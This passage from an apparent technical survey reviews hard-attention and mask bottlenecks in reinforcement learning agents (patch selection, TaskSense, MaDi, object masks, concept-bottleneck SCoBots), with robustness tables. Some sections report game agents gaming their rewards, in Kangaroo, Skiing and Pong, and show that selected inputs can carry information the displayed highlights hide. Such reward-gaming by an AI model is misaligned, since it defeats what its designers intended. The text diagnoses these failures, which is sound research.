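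Positions alone are enough to drive a car, which surprised Tang and colleagues. They attribute it to the selector and the controller developing together. If the selector always puts the edge of the road first, the controller can treat the first pair of coordinates as the position of that edge. The patches with the most votes contained the red and white markers at bends in CarRacing and the fireballs in DoomTakeCover, while patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless.

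### Training by evolution

Sorting patches and discarding most of them gives no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the whole agent with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). The algorithm keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over all 3,667 parameters. In each generation, it draws 256 candidate agents from this distribution and scores each by its average over 16 episodes of CarRacing or 5 of DoomTakeCover. It then moves the distribution's centre towards the better candidates and reshapes it, widening the search in promising directions and narrowing it near a good solution.

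CMA-ES describes the shape of the distribution with a table of how every parameter varies with every other. This table has about 6.7 million distinct entries for 3,667 parameters, and would have about 100 billion for the 445,955 parameters of the conventionally trained network in the comparison. CMA-ES is therefore practical only for very small models, and this one is small partly because it passes on 20 numbers instead of an image.

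The method also needs a lot of training. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares put the original run at 2,000 generations, or 8.2 million episodes for CarRacing. Each candidate gets a single score for all its choices, which doesn't show which selections helped. Pinto and Tavares also found that evolution tends to get stuck. Once the controller has adapted to one way of selecting, changing the selector usually makes the agent worse, even if a better combination of the two exists. They suspect that CMA-ES is too greedy for a model with two interdependent parts.

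An alternative to evolution is still to sample selections and reward the good ones. *EVA* (2026) uses one such algorithm, REINFORCE, to teach an image classifier where to look.

### Scores on original and altered scenes

On the original games, the agent averaged 914 ± 15 in CarRacing and 1,125 ± 589 in DoomTakeCover (± standard deviation between episodes). The best earlier results, 906 ± 21 and 1,092 ± 556, both came from a "world model" agent, which learns to compress and reconstruct frames and then acts on the compressed version. With 100 episodes each, the difference in DoomTakeCover could easily be due to chance. The small agent matched much larger ones, which is good evidence that these two games need very little visual information.

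To test robustness, Tang and colleagues changed the scenes without retraining. In CarRacing they shifted the colours of the road and grass by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, added black bars at the sides of the screen, or placed a red blob ahead and to the right of the car. In DoomTakeCover they raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or added a blue blob with text. They compared their agent with three others: the world model, a network of the same architecture trained end to end by a genetic algorithm (GA), and a network trained with PPO, a standard gradient-based method for learning from rewards.

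| Scene | Patch agent | World model | GA | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 | 859 ± 79 | 865 ± 159 |
| Shifted colours | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 | 442 ± 362 | 505 ± 464 |
| Black side bars | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 | 675 ± 254 | 615 ± 217 |
| Red blob | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 | 833 ± 135 | 855 ± 172 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 ± 589 | 959 ± 564 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 ± 560 | 243 ± 104 | – | – |
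| New floor texture | 1,120 ± 613 | 218 ± 69 | – | – |
| Hovering text | 1,035 ± 627 | 240 ± 63 | – | – |

The patch agent had the highest average in every scene, and its largest loss was 17%, in the scene with higher walls. Tang and colleagues' statement that the baselines fail is true of most cells in the table, but not of the red blob scene, where PPO lost 10 points and the patch agent lost 16.

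In a much larger test on ordinary tracks, the patch agent failed more often than the world model. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) ran both agents on 2 million randomly generated tracks. Their average scores were almost equal, at 903 ± 49 for the patch agent and 899 ± 46 for the world model. But the patch agent scored 150 or less about 25 times per million tracks, and the world model about 9.5 times. Over 2 million tracks that is roughly 50 failures against 19, too large a gap to attribute to chance. Both agents failed mostly on tracks with abrupt changes in radius and angle, and the patch agent had two distinct kinds of failure while the world model had one. None of these tracks contained a distractor, so the result doesn't contradict the altered-scene scores, but an average over 100 episodes can't reveal failures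 this rare.

### How much of this is due to the bottleneck?

Every baseline in the table differs from the patch agent in something besides the bottleneck. The world model and the GA network have about 4.7 million parameters, and their controllers act on a compressed version of the whole frame. Evolution alone doesn't explain the patch agent's robustness, since the GA network also evolved and lost almost half its score when the colours shifted.

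The two large networks share an architecture and differ in training, yet with black bars they scored 166 and 675, so training alone can produce a gap of about 500 points. The patch agent led the GA network by 225 points in the same scene. A difference of this size is weak evidence about any single design feature when the agents also differ in size, training and inputs. The PPO network was also not a strong baseline. Tang and colleagues found few published solutions to CarRacing, so they used the better of two PPO implementations from online forums and code repositories, neither of which reached 900.

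Passing positions instead of pixels may matter as much as hard selection. The controller never receives a colour, so a colour shift can affect it only by changing which patches are selected or their order. A fairer comparison would keep the same votes and positions but replace the top ten with a weighted average of all 529 positions. If this soft version handled the altered scenes equally well, the robustness would be due to the positions rather than to hard selection. Tang and colleagues liken their method to spatial softmax, an existing method that compresses an image into a few key positions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a related distinction between attention that reweights a network's internal features and attention that restricts the raw input.

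The test scenes also favoured the agent. Tang and colleagues say that their modifications "are catered to attention-based methods" and that they left the important objects unchanged. They write that the agent might have done as badly as the other methods, or worse, if they had altered the road markings or the fireballs.

### Three ways to mislead the selector

The agent failed under some changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a second lane parallel to the road, the selector picked patches on the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. They comment that the agent's robustness comes from attending to the right thing, not from reasoning about the scene. The two lanes had different blue values, but the controller receives no colours, so it couldn't use that difference.

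The agent also failed when the grass was replaced with online videos. In one run the car stopped while the selected patches lay on a cat's white belly, and in another the patches lay on a fighting game. The displayed patches were useful for debugging here because they made it easy to see that the selector was at fault.

The agent trained on grass failed when the background was random noise, scoring −58 ± 12. A car that visits no tiles for 1,000 frames scores −100. The agent's selector picked only patches of noise, perhaps because it ranks detailed patches above plain ones and so would choose noise over a smooth grey road. This guess fits the earlier finding that patches with few votes are mostly featureless, but the new floor texture in DoomTakeCover did little harm.

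Tang and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch on the noisy background, hoping they would learn to select the road. These agents also selected only noise, yet they drove around much of the track. They scored 452 ± 210 with 5 patches, 577 ± 243 with 10 and 660 ± 259 with 20.

### How a selection of noise reveals the road

If the selector picks only noise, none of the selected patches lie on the road, so their positions indicate where the road is. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that the agent estimated the lane's position from how many selected patches were on the left and right of the screen.

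A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that the selector picks background patches at random, and that the road covers 30% of the left half of the screen and none of the right half. The left half then contains 0.35 / 0.85 = 41% of the background, so on average 4.1 of ten selected patches fall there. If the road is on the right instead, the average is 5.9. The controller can learn to steer towards the side with fewer patches. The count is unreliable with few patches and improves with more:

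| Patches kept | Change in the left-hand count when the road switches sides (model) | Random variation in the count (model) | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 660 ± 259 |

Because the road is invented, the exact values don't matter, but the trend matches the scores. The trend also explains why a tighter bottleneck didn't help. Tang and colleagues had thought fewer patches might force the agent to focus on the road, but the agent only got a poorer estimate from the noise.

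Evolution never produced a selector that picks the road, possibly because it got stuck in the way Pinto and Tavares describe. If the selector began to pick the road, a controller that steers away from the selected patches would do badly, so the controller would have to reverse its steering at the same time.

### Reading the highlighted patches

The agent uses the road to steer, although all ten highlighted patches are on the noise and none are on the road. Someone looking at the highlights would naturally conclude that it ignores the road. This is an example of the result that the choice of patches can carry information absent from the patches themselves, and it occurred in a design that looks transparent.

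The number of possible selections leaves plenty of room for such information. An unordered choice of ten patches can carry about 69 bits, but this agent passes its patches in order of importance, which adds about 22:

log₂(529 × 528 × … × 520) ≈ 90 bits per frame

The raw image has 96 × 96 × 3 × 8 = 221,184 bits, so the bottleneck cuts the capacity by a factor of about 2,400. It still has more than 50 times the capacity needed to choose among the three actions in DoomTakeCover, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. These figures are upper limits, and real frames surely use much less, since neighbouring patches overlap and look alike.

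The selector's simplicity limits what it could hide. It has 1,184 parameters, no memory of earlier frames and no information about where a patch lies, because Tang and colleagues left out the position signal that transformers usually add. It can't easily reserve a patch on the left of the screen to mean "go left", since two identical patches get the same number of votes wherever they are. In the noise experiment, the selector only had to pick noisy patches, not locate the road, because the positions of those patches indicated where the road was. A larger selector with position signals wouldn't have this limit.

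The highlights can also mislead because they show the content of each patch, which the controller never receives, and don't show which of the ten positions the controller uses. In DoomTakeCover, the selector picked fireballs, but the controller may not use their positions to dodge. Pinto and Tavares evolved an agent for the same game that receives the position of only one object. It follows the rightmost monster, ignores the fireballs and moves rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the agent's current position. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the patch agent, so Pinto and Tavares suspect that the patch agent's controller may also rely on periodic movement and ignore the fireball coordinates. The similar scores don't prove this, but it could be tested directly by overwriting the fireball coordinates before they reach the controller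 and checking whether the actions change.

Highlights are still useful as a warning. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked how much attention agents gave each object while training on modified versions of Pong. In one version the agents kept attending to a distractor ball and began attending to their own paddles late, at about the time performance improved. Such a profile can show an inspector where to look for an unintended strategy. A profile of the noise-trained agent would rightly cause concern, but the inspector would need further tests to find out how the agent was driving.

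### Changing what the selector sees

The first major successor kept the top-ten selection but changed its input. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) evolved an agent that is permutation-invariant, meaning that shuffling its inputs doesn't change its output. Each of 256 image patches goes to a copy of the same small network, and soft attention combines their outputs into a 32-by-32 grid of codes. A hard selector then picks ten codes from the grid. The agent scored 732 ± 161 in CarRacing when the patches were reshuffled every 25 frames, compared with 801 ± 147 without reshuffling.

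They also tested it on new backgrounds without retraining. For comparison they used the original patch agent and NetRand, a technique that randomises an input layer during training, both separately and together:

| Background | Patch agent | NetRand | NetRand with patch agent | Permutation-invariant agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grass | 901 ± 54 | 480 ± 144 | 885 ± 64 | 801 ± 147 |
| "KOF" (fighting game) | −81 ± 4 | 20 ± 84 | −51 ± 14 | 646 ± 189 |
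| "Mt. Fuji" | −57 ± 38 | 356 ± 159 | 709 ± 94 | 503 ± 152 |
| "Ukiyoe" | −107 ± 50 | 533 ± 111 | 656 ± 131 | 661 ± 140 |
| "DS" | −56 ± 23 | −27 ± 34 | 122 ± 134 | 171 ± 146 |

These results come closer to isolating the bottleneck's effect than the 2020 comparison did. The patch agent failed completely on all four pictures. Adding NetRand to the same hard-attention design raised its score by more than 750 points on two of them, but the agent still failed on the fighting game. Hard selection was therefore not enough for robustness to new backgrounds, and the selector's input accounted for most of the difference. NetRand without patch selection drove poorly even on grass, but it kept its score on the "Ukiyoe" background.

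Tang and Ha attribute their agent's robustness to a learned representation that leaves out irrelevant information. Changes to the input may also have contributed, since the new agent works from greyscale images and differences between successive frames, while the old one used single colour frames. The new agent also lacks much of what made the old one easy to inspect. Soft attention mixes every patch into every code, so the ten selected codes don't correspond to ten places in the image, and a distractor can reach the controller through any of them. The patches that Tang and Ha highlight are only those with the largest weights in the soft layer.

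### Fewer, larger pieces

Pinto and Tavares instead made the bottleneck narrower. Their agent reduces each frame to at most eight colours, treats each connected region of one colour as an object, and describes it with 11 numbers, which cover properties such as size, colour and position. An average CarRacing frame yields about 13 objects, compared with 529 patches. The selector picks one object, and the controller receives the coordinates of its centre. At one-pixel precision, the coordinates carry at most about 13 bits per frame. The whole agent has 1,406 parameters.

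For a fair comparison they retrained the patch agent with half the population, half the generations and half the episodes per candidate. The ranges here are 95% confidence intervals for the average over 400 episodes:

| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, ten kept | 888.7 ± 5.8 | 959.3 ± 58.9 |
| Objects, one kept | 910.4 ± 1.3 | 930.7 ± 57.2 |
| Objects, ten kept | – | 1,192.8 ± 75.3 |

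The patch agent's design therefore also worked for other researchers, though on the smaller budget it scored just under the 900 points that count as solving CarRacing. One object was enough for driving. The agent mostly selected the smaller area of grass, which is usually on the side the car must turn towards. In DoomTakeCover, the agent did clearly better with ten objects than with one, and it seemed to react more to fireballs. The ten-object version also had a larger selector and larger image filters, so the number of objects may not be the only reason.

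The scores come from the original scenes, so they don't measure how the agent handles distractors. An object's centre depends on the shape of the whole region, so a distractor that merges with the grass or cuts it in two could move the coordinates even when the selector still picks the grass. Pinto and Tavares name real-world images as a crucial next step.

### Evolved selection in a language model

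The same training method also works on top of a large model if the selector is small. *An Evolved Universal Transformer Memory* (Cetin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used CMA-ES to evolve a network of about 4,000 parameters that manages the memory of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, without changing the model itself. As the model reads a long text, it stores values for every token (a word or part of a word). At regular intervals, the evolved network scores each stored token based on the attention that token has received so far, and deletes those that score below zero.

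Training used three tasks and 670 generations. On InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with very long texts, the average score rose from 1.05 to 11.00 with 40% of the memory. This tenfold gain is less impressive than it looks because the starting score was very low. On a Japanese benchmark, the average score rose from 21.2 to 24.4 with 82% of the memory. On LongBench, which supplied the training tasks, scores on the other tasks improved by an average of 7% relative to the full-memory model, but some individual scores fell. Cetin and colleagues also applied the evolved network, without retraining, to a larger language model and to models for computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and report that the benefits carried over.

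These results show that evolved hard selection doesn't have to reduce capability and can sometimes increase it. An inspector can learn less from this kind of selection than from the ten patches, because a deleted token can still affect the output, as with pruned attention links. Each layer and attention head deletes its own set of tokens, and the stored values of later tokens may already contain some of the deleted token's content.

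## Agents trained with learned masks, object masks and concept layers

Tang and colleagues tested their agent on altered scenes they chose themselves, all of which left the important objects unchanged. A shared benchmark is less likely to favor one design. The Distracting Control Suite is such a benchmark for simulated robots, and some of its distractions also change the important objects.

### What distractions do to ordinary agents

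Stone and colleagues built the suite on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The agent receives only images, and a perfect episode is worth about 1,000 points. The physics stays the same and only the picture changes:

| Distraction | What changes |
|---|---|
| Background | A video replaces the plain backdrop, either frozen on one frame or playing back and forth |
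| Colour | The red, green and blue values of every object shift at random, up to a set limit |
| Camera | The camera moves to a random position in front of the scene, at up to 2.5 times the usual distance, and may tilt sideways |

A difficulty setting from 0 to 1 scales the colour and camera changes. The best agents trained on plain scenes lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2 and a colour setting of 0.6. Training on the distractions helped with background and camera changes but not colour changes. More training videos raised scores on unseen videos only up to a point.

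A moving camera, changing colours and video backgrounds together lower agents' scores sharply, even at low settings. One of the best agents averaged 820 points on plain scenes, 343 on the "easy" benchmark with moving distractions and 103 on the "medium" one, although it had trained on those distractions. On the medium benchmark, agents hardly did better than one whose camera pointed away from the scene. The distractions also compound. At the easy settings, the agent that averaged 820 points on plain scenes kept 80% of its score with only the camera moving, 97% with only the colours changing and 87% with only video backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 = 68% with all three, but it kept 42%.

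Even a hard mask that removed the entire background would deal with only one of the three distractions. The other two change how the robot itself looks, and a useful mask has to keep the robot visible.

### Hard masks with a reliable selector

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained agents on Atari video games after blacking out everything except the objects:

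> game frame → boxes around the objects → mask → convolutional network → action

A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, so it easily picks up how neighbouring things relate. The object boxes come from OCAtari, which locates objects using the game's memory instead of the picture, so new colours can't change what the selector picks. This means the robustness proof's condition that the selection stays the same holds almost by design, and the experiment measures how much a hard filter helps when its selector rarely makes mistakes.

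The versions differ in what they keep of each object:

| Input | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Pixels (no filter) | The whole frame in greyscale |
| Object mask | Each object's original appearance inside its box, black elsewhere |
| Binary mask | A plain white box for each object |
| Class mask | A plain box with one shade for each type of object |
| Planes | A separate black-and-white image for each type of object |
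| Object list | Numbers such as position and size, with no image |

Every agent trained with PPO for 40 million frames on the unaltered games, and Blüml and colleagues then tested it on altered versions. The agents with pixels and with the first three masks also have the same network and input size. This comparison therefore comes much closer to isolating the filter than the one between Tang and colleagues' small agent and its large rivals. Some of the scores, averaged over three training runs:

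| Game | Pixels | Object mask | Binary mask | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Boxers in new colours | −2 | 77 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Breakout, original | 290 | 324 | 360 | 380 | 49 |
| Paddle and ball redder | 52 | 171 | 349 | 374 | 47 |
| Freeway, original | 32 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| All cars black | 23 | 22 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Riverraid, original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
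| New set of colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 7,995 | 3,583 |
| Straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 | 3,063 |

The masks did not lower scores on these original games, and they prevented most of the damage from new colours. But hard selection is only part of the reason. In Boxing and Freeway, the colour changes affected objects that the mask lets through. The object mask, which keeps their appearance, helped only partly in Boxing and not at all in Freeway. The binary mask, which discards appearance as well as background, kept nearly the full score in both. Discarding colour may help Tang and colleagues' agent in the same way. In Riverraid, however, the object mask kept 97% of the score and the pixel agent 5%, so removing the background was enough there.

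### Where the lost detail matters

In Riverraid, a jet flies along a river and shoots at targets. The masks delete the river because it is part of the background. On the original game, the masked agents did as well as the pixel agent, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. When Blüml and colleagues replaced the river with a straight one of constant width, the masked agents lost 63% to 67% of their score and the pixel agent lost 15%. Another pixel agent, trained with the older DQN method, improved its score from 8,987 to 13,066, which suggests that the straight river is easier for an agent that can see it.

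A good score on the original game therefore doesn't show that the mask keeps everything the task needs. The agent can memorise a fact about the training environment that the mask hides, and the missing information affects its score only when that fact changes. Agents that see the background can also fail when it changes. In MsPacman, the masks delete the maze, yet masked agents scored 4,549 to 7,188 on the first level, while the pixel agent, which sees the maze, scored 3,174. All of them had apparently learned only that maze, since on the second level, which has a different one, the masked agents scored 264 to 435 and the pixel agent 168.

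The agent trained on the object list scored 49 in Breakout, where the masked agents scored 271 to 380, and half as much as the pixel agent in MsPacman, even though the list contains the objects' positions. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the loss of spatial relationships. An agent can in principle calculate these from coordinates, but they may be harder to learn from a list than from an image. The list also covers two frames instead of four.

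Masks do little to protect agents against changes in how a game behaves. *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, reports results on a version of Freeway in which all the cars stop at the edge of the road. This makes crossing trivial, yet the agents with object masks, binary masks and object lists scored zero. When the two boxers in a boxing game switched positions, the pixel agent's score fell from 91 to 57, and the object-mask agent's from 93 to −6. Both scores after the switch vary by more than 40 points between runs, so it is uncertain which agent did better, but the mask gave no visible protection.

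Labelling the objects adds another weakness. In Amidar, replacing the enemy warriors with pigs leaves the rules unchanged, but the score of the agent with labelled planes fell from 526 to 108. The pigs may have gone into a plane that had been empty throughout training. The swap did not hurt the agent with the binary mask, which has no labels.

### A mask learned from the agent's own actions

Outside old video games, no memory readout gives the positions of the objects, and the agent has to learn what to keep. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, added a learned mask to DreamerV3, a world-model agent. DreamerV3 compresses each frame into an internal state, learns to redraw the frame from that state and to predict later states, and trains its controller on the predictions. Because it has to redraw the whole frame, it spends much of its capacity on backgrounds. TaskSense changes this as follows:

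1. A small network takes the internal state from the previous frame and gives each cell of an 8-by-8 grid a value between 0 and 1.
2. The agent multiplies every pixel of the new frame by the value of its cell. It also passes on the grid of values, so that a dimmed pixel doesn't look like a dark one.
3. The world model learns to redraw only the masked frame.
4. Another small network predicts which action the agent took from the difference between two successive encoded frames.

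Training penalises the average grid value, which pushes the mask towards black and, by itself, could remove everything. Step 4 counteracts this penalty, because the action can't be predicted if the mask hides the parts that the action moves.

During training, the grid values come from relaxed random gates like those of Draye and colleagues. At test time the agent uses the underlying probabilities, which are never exactly zero, so TaskSense's attention is soft and a bright enough background can still pass through the mask. Unusually, its selector doesn't receive the current frame, so a sudden distractor can't change the mask on the frame where it appears. The distractor can still pass through that mask, alter the internal state and change the next mask.

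Islam and Huber compared the two agents on six tasks, with five training runs each. For the distracting version, they changed only the background, not the camera or the robot's colours, using a new random video frame at every step.

| Task | Plain: TaskSense | Plain: DreamerV3 | Distracting: TaskSense | Distracting: DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
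| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Average | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense scored higher than DreamerV3 on every task with distractions, by 23% on average, but most of the gain comes from three tasks. Both agents failed almost completely at hopping and did poorly on the pole task. On the plain tasks, TaskSense scored 9% lower on average and 35% lower on Walker Run, although Islam and Huber say that it matches DreamerV3 there. TaskSense also did better at Walker Run with distractions than without them, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs or a problem in training on the plain version.

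On Cheetah Run, the full TaskSense agent's mask concentrates on the cheetah's legs. Removing the action-prediction step makes the mask diffuse and substantially lowers scores on distracting tasks, so the pressure to pass less information was not enough to make the agent select the right information.

Replacing the random masks with deterministic ones also caused a large drop. Islam and Huber argue that random masks make the agent robust by giving it many different partial views of each scene. If so, some of the benefit comes from varied training rather than from hiding the background at test time.

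The action-prediction step also has a drawback, because it favours whatever the agent's own actions move. Islam and Huber acknowledge that this may differ from what matters for long-term reward. For example, a driver has to respond to traffic lights but cannot control them.

### Soft masks and varied training images

An earlier method, *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024), separates the effect of the mask from the effect of varied training. It puts a small network in front of an ordinary agent to dim each pixel by a factor between 0 and 1. The network adds only 0.2% to the agent's parameters and learns only from the error of the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward.

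The agents trained on plain scenes and then faced unfamiliar videos in the background. Grooten and colleagues trained them with and without the mask, and with and without blending random photographs into the training images. The average scores over six tasks were:

| Training images | No mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 175 | 183 |
| Blended with random photographs | 481 | 664 |

The mask added 8 points with plain training images and 183 with blended ones. Grooten and colleagues argue that a constant background doesn't disturb the critic's estimates, so training doesn't push the mask to hide it. Random photographs make the irrelevant pixels vary while the reward stays the same, so hiding them reduces the error. Tang and Ha's results with NetRand also fit this account, since randomising the input during training made the ten-patch agent work on some new backgrounds. A selector seems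 to learn to ignore backgrounds mainly when they vary during training.

On plain test scenes, the mask lowered the average score only slightly, from 875 for the agent with blended images alone to 865. Grooten and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen. With videos playing behind the dot, the masked agent earned 0.74 points per step near the end of an episode, compared with 0.47 for the next best agent.

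On the Distracting Control Suite, with all three distractions set to 0.1, the masked agent scored 459, the agent with blended images alone scored 363, and a method called SGQN scored 473. SGQN uses masks only during training, to teach the network which pixels matter, and its controller receives the whole image at test time. An agent can thus be about as robust to these distractions without a bottleneck.

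Two other designs from around 2019 use soft attention. APRiL (attention-privileged reinforcement learning) trains an image-based agent alongside one that receives the simulator's true state, and aligns their attention. Mott, Zoran and colleagues built an Atari agent whose memory generates queries about the image and receives softmax-weighted averages in return. Their results, like those of MaDi and TaskSense, therefore don't test a hard bottleneck.

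### Does the hardness or width of the selection matter?

None of these experiments varies only whether the selection is hard or soft. Grooten and colleagues tried masks of zeros and ones and mention that these were more difficult to train, but give no scores. Islam and Huber compared random with deterministic masks, but both kinds are soft at test time. Blüml and colleagues kept the selection hard throughout and varied what information about each object reached the agent. Their results support discarding irrelevant detail, but can't show whether strongly dimming the background would have worked as well as deleting it.

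There is also little evidence on whether selecting fewer patches or objects keeps distractors out better. Tang and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 20 patches, and Pinto and Tavares compared one and ten objects, but neither comparison shows whether it does.

A direct way to separate the effects of mask hardness and width would be to train the same agent several times on the same images, once with a soft mask and the other times with hard masks that keep, say, 5%, 20% or 50% of the cells, and then compare scores on plain and distracting scenes.

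Modular networks offer a form of top-k selection that chooses among parts of the network rather than parts of the image. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, from 2019, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues split a network's memory into modules that compete to process each input. At every step, the k modules for which the input is most relevant update their states, and the rest keep their old ones. An active module reads the input through soft attention and can also read the states of inactive modules. Changing k would therefore change how many modules are active at once, but it wouldn't guarantee that the network ignores a distractor.

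### An agent that acts on named relations

A concept layer for reinforcement learning needs different concepts from one for image classification. A player has to know where things are in relation to each other as well as what they look like. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which have two concept layers in a row:

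> frame → objects and their properties → relations between objects → decision tree → action

The object layer lists each object's type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. A fixed set of functions then computes properties and relations such as an object's speed or the horizontal distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values. An algorithm called VIPER then trains a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, to imitate the network. An inspector can follow the tree's questions for any frame. In Skiing, for example, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

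The relations matter more for the tree than for the network. Without them, the tree did worse on six of nine games, but the network did worse on only one. A network can calculate a distance from two coordinates, which is hard for a tree that compares one value at a time with a threshold. An agent that people can read therefore depends more on its designers supplying the right concepts.

Delfosse and colleagues trained the agents for 20 million frames, with and without human guidance. Guidance meant removing concepts that they considered irrelevant and, in some games, adding rewards. The last column gives their ordinary agent's score on an older version of each game:

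| Game | Ordinary agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Ordinary agent, older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 10,433 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 100 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −22,983 |

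The unguided agent did about as well as the ordinary one or better, so the concept layers didn't obviously hurt performance under these conditions. But the ordinary agent is a weak baseline in some games. It scored about five times as much on the older version of Asterix and 17 times as much on the older version of Kangaroo. Those versions don't repeat actions at random, and the training also clipped rewards to a small range, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of the SCoBots. Still, they suggest that matching the ordinary agent in either game isn't evidence of strong play.

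### A wrong goal in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues read the unguided agent's decision tree, they found that it chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

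This misleading correlation can't be detected from a standard score, because the strategy wins in the original game. To test their interpretation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBot and ordinary agents dropped to about the level of random play, so the ordinary agents had learned a similar shortcut.

Heatmaps of the ordinary agents had shown no sign of a problem. They marked the ball and both paddles as important, as one would expect from a sensible player. Such maps show which objects affect the output, but not how. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues in which only 7% of claims about agents based on heatmaps had experimental support. The Pong finding does have such support, because hiding the opponent tested the explanation directly.

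Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent scored 17.5 on the original game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. Deleting an object in advance is a hard selection that doesn't depend on the input, so the choice of what to pass can't reveal the opponent's position to the tree. The position can still affect the agent indirectly, by changing where the ball goes.

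Blüml and colleagues dispute that named concepts are necessary to solve this problem. They tested their own agents on the hidden-opponent version and on one with a "lazy" opponent, which stands still while the ball flies away from it:

| Version of Pong | Pixels | Object mask | Binary mask | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Lazy opponent | −4 | 20 | 11 | 12 | −21 |
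| Hidden opponent | – | 21 | 21 | 21 | −21 |

The masked agents coped much better than the pixel agent, even though their training images still showed the opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network on a masked image gives more weight to the ball because the ball touches the paddle. This protection isn't reliable, since the binary mask's confidence interval with the lazy opponent runs from −2 to 20. Not every pixel agent failed either, as one trained with a method called C51 scored 18.

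The agent given the object list did worst, with the lowest possible score against the lazy opponent. Readable inputs don't keep an agent from learning a shortcut, and may make it easier for the agent to find one. In the SCoBot, readable inputs helped because people could see the shortcut in the tree and remove it. A mask can reduce the risk of a shortcut, but a picture of the masked frame wouldn't have revealed this one, because the ball and both paddles were all in the frame.

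### What the designers have to supply

In these experiments, the SCoBots' object layer used almost perfect descriptions that OCAtari took from the game's memory, rather than learning to detect objects from images. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues removed 5% of objects and added position errors of around 3 pixels. Agents with a neural network in place of the tree learned about as well with these errors as without them on every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but random errors are easier to average out than those of a detector that consistently overlooks one kind of object.

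People also chose the relations and removed the irrelevant ones separately for each game. This reduced average training time to about 7.6 hours, compared with 12.5 for the full lists and 10.8 for the ordinary agent. In Seaquest, which has many objects, training with the full list took 25 hours. Doubling the number of objects from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. But people can remove a concept that matters, which may be why the guided agent scored lower in Boxing (69 compared with 97).

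In two games, Delfosse and colleagues guided the agents mostly with extra rewards. Kangaroo gives more points for punching monkeys than for climbing up to rescue the captive young kangaroo, so agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. After the researchers added a reward for moving in the correct direction on each floor and for going up, the agent completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags, but it stopped between two flags to keep collecting the reward, so they had to add a reward for speed.

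The named concepts made these rewards easy to write, but they didn't prevent a new wrong goal. The comparison with ordinary agents in these games is also uneven, because the ordinary agents didn't get the extra rewards and might have improved with them too.

A list of objects is unsuitable for some tasks. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of MsPacman, where the player has to find a way through a maze. The distance between the player and a ghost is of little use if there is a wall between them, and the researchers' agent has no concept for walls or paths.

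## Image and text classifiers tested with distracting or adversarial input

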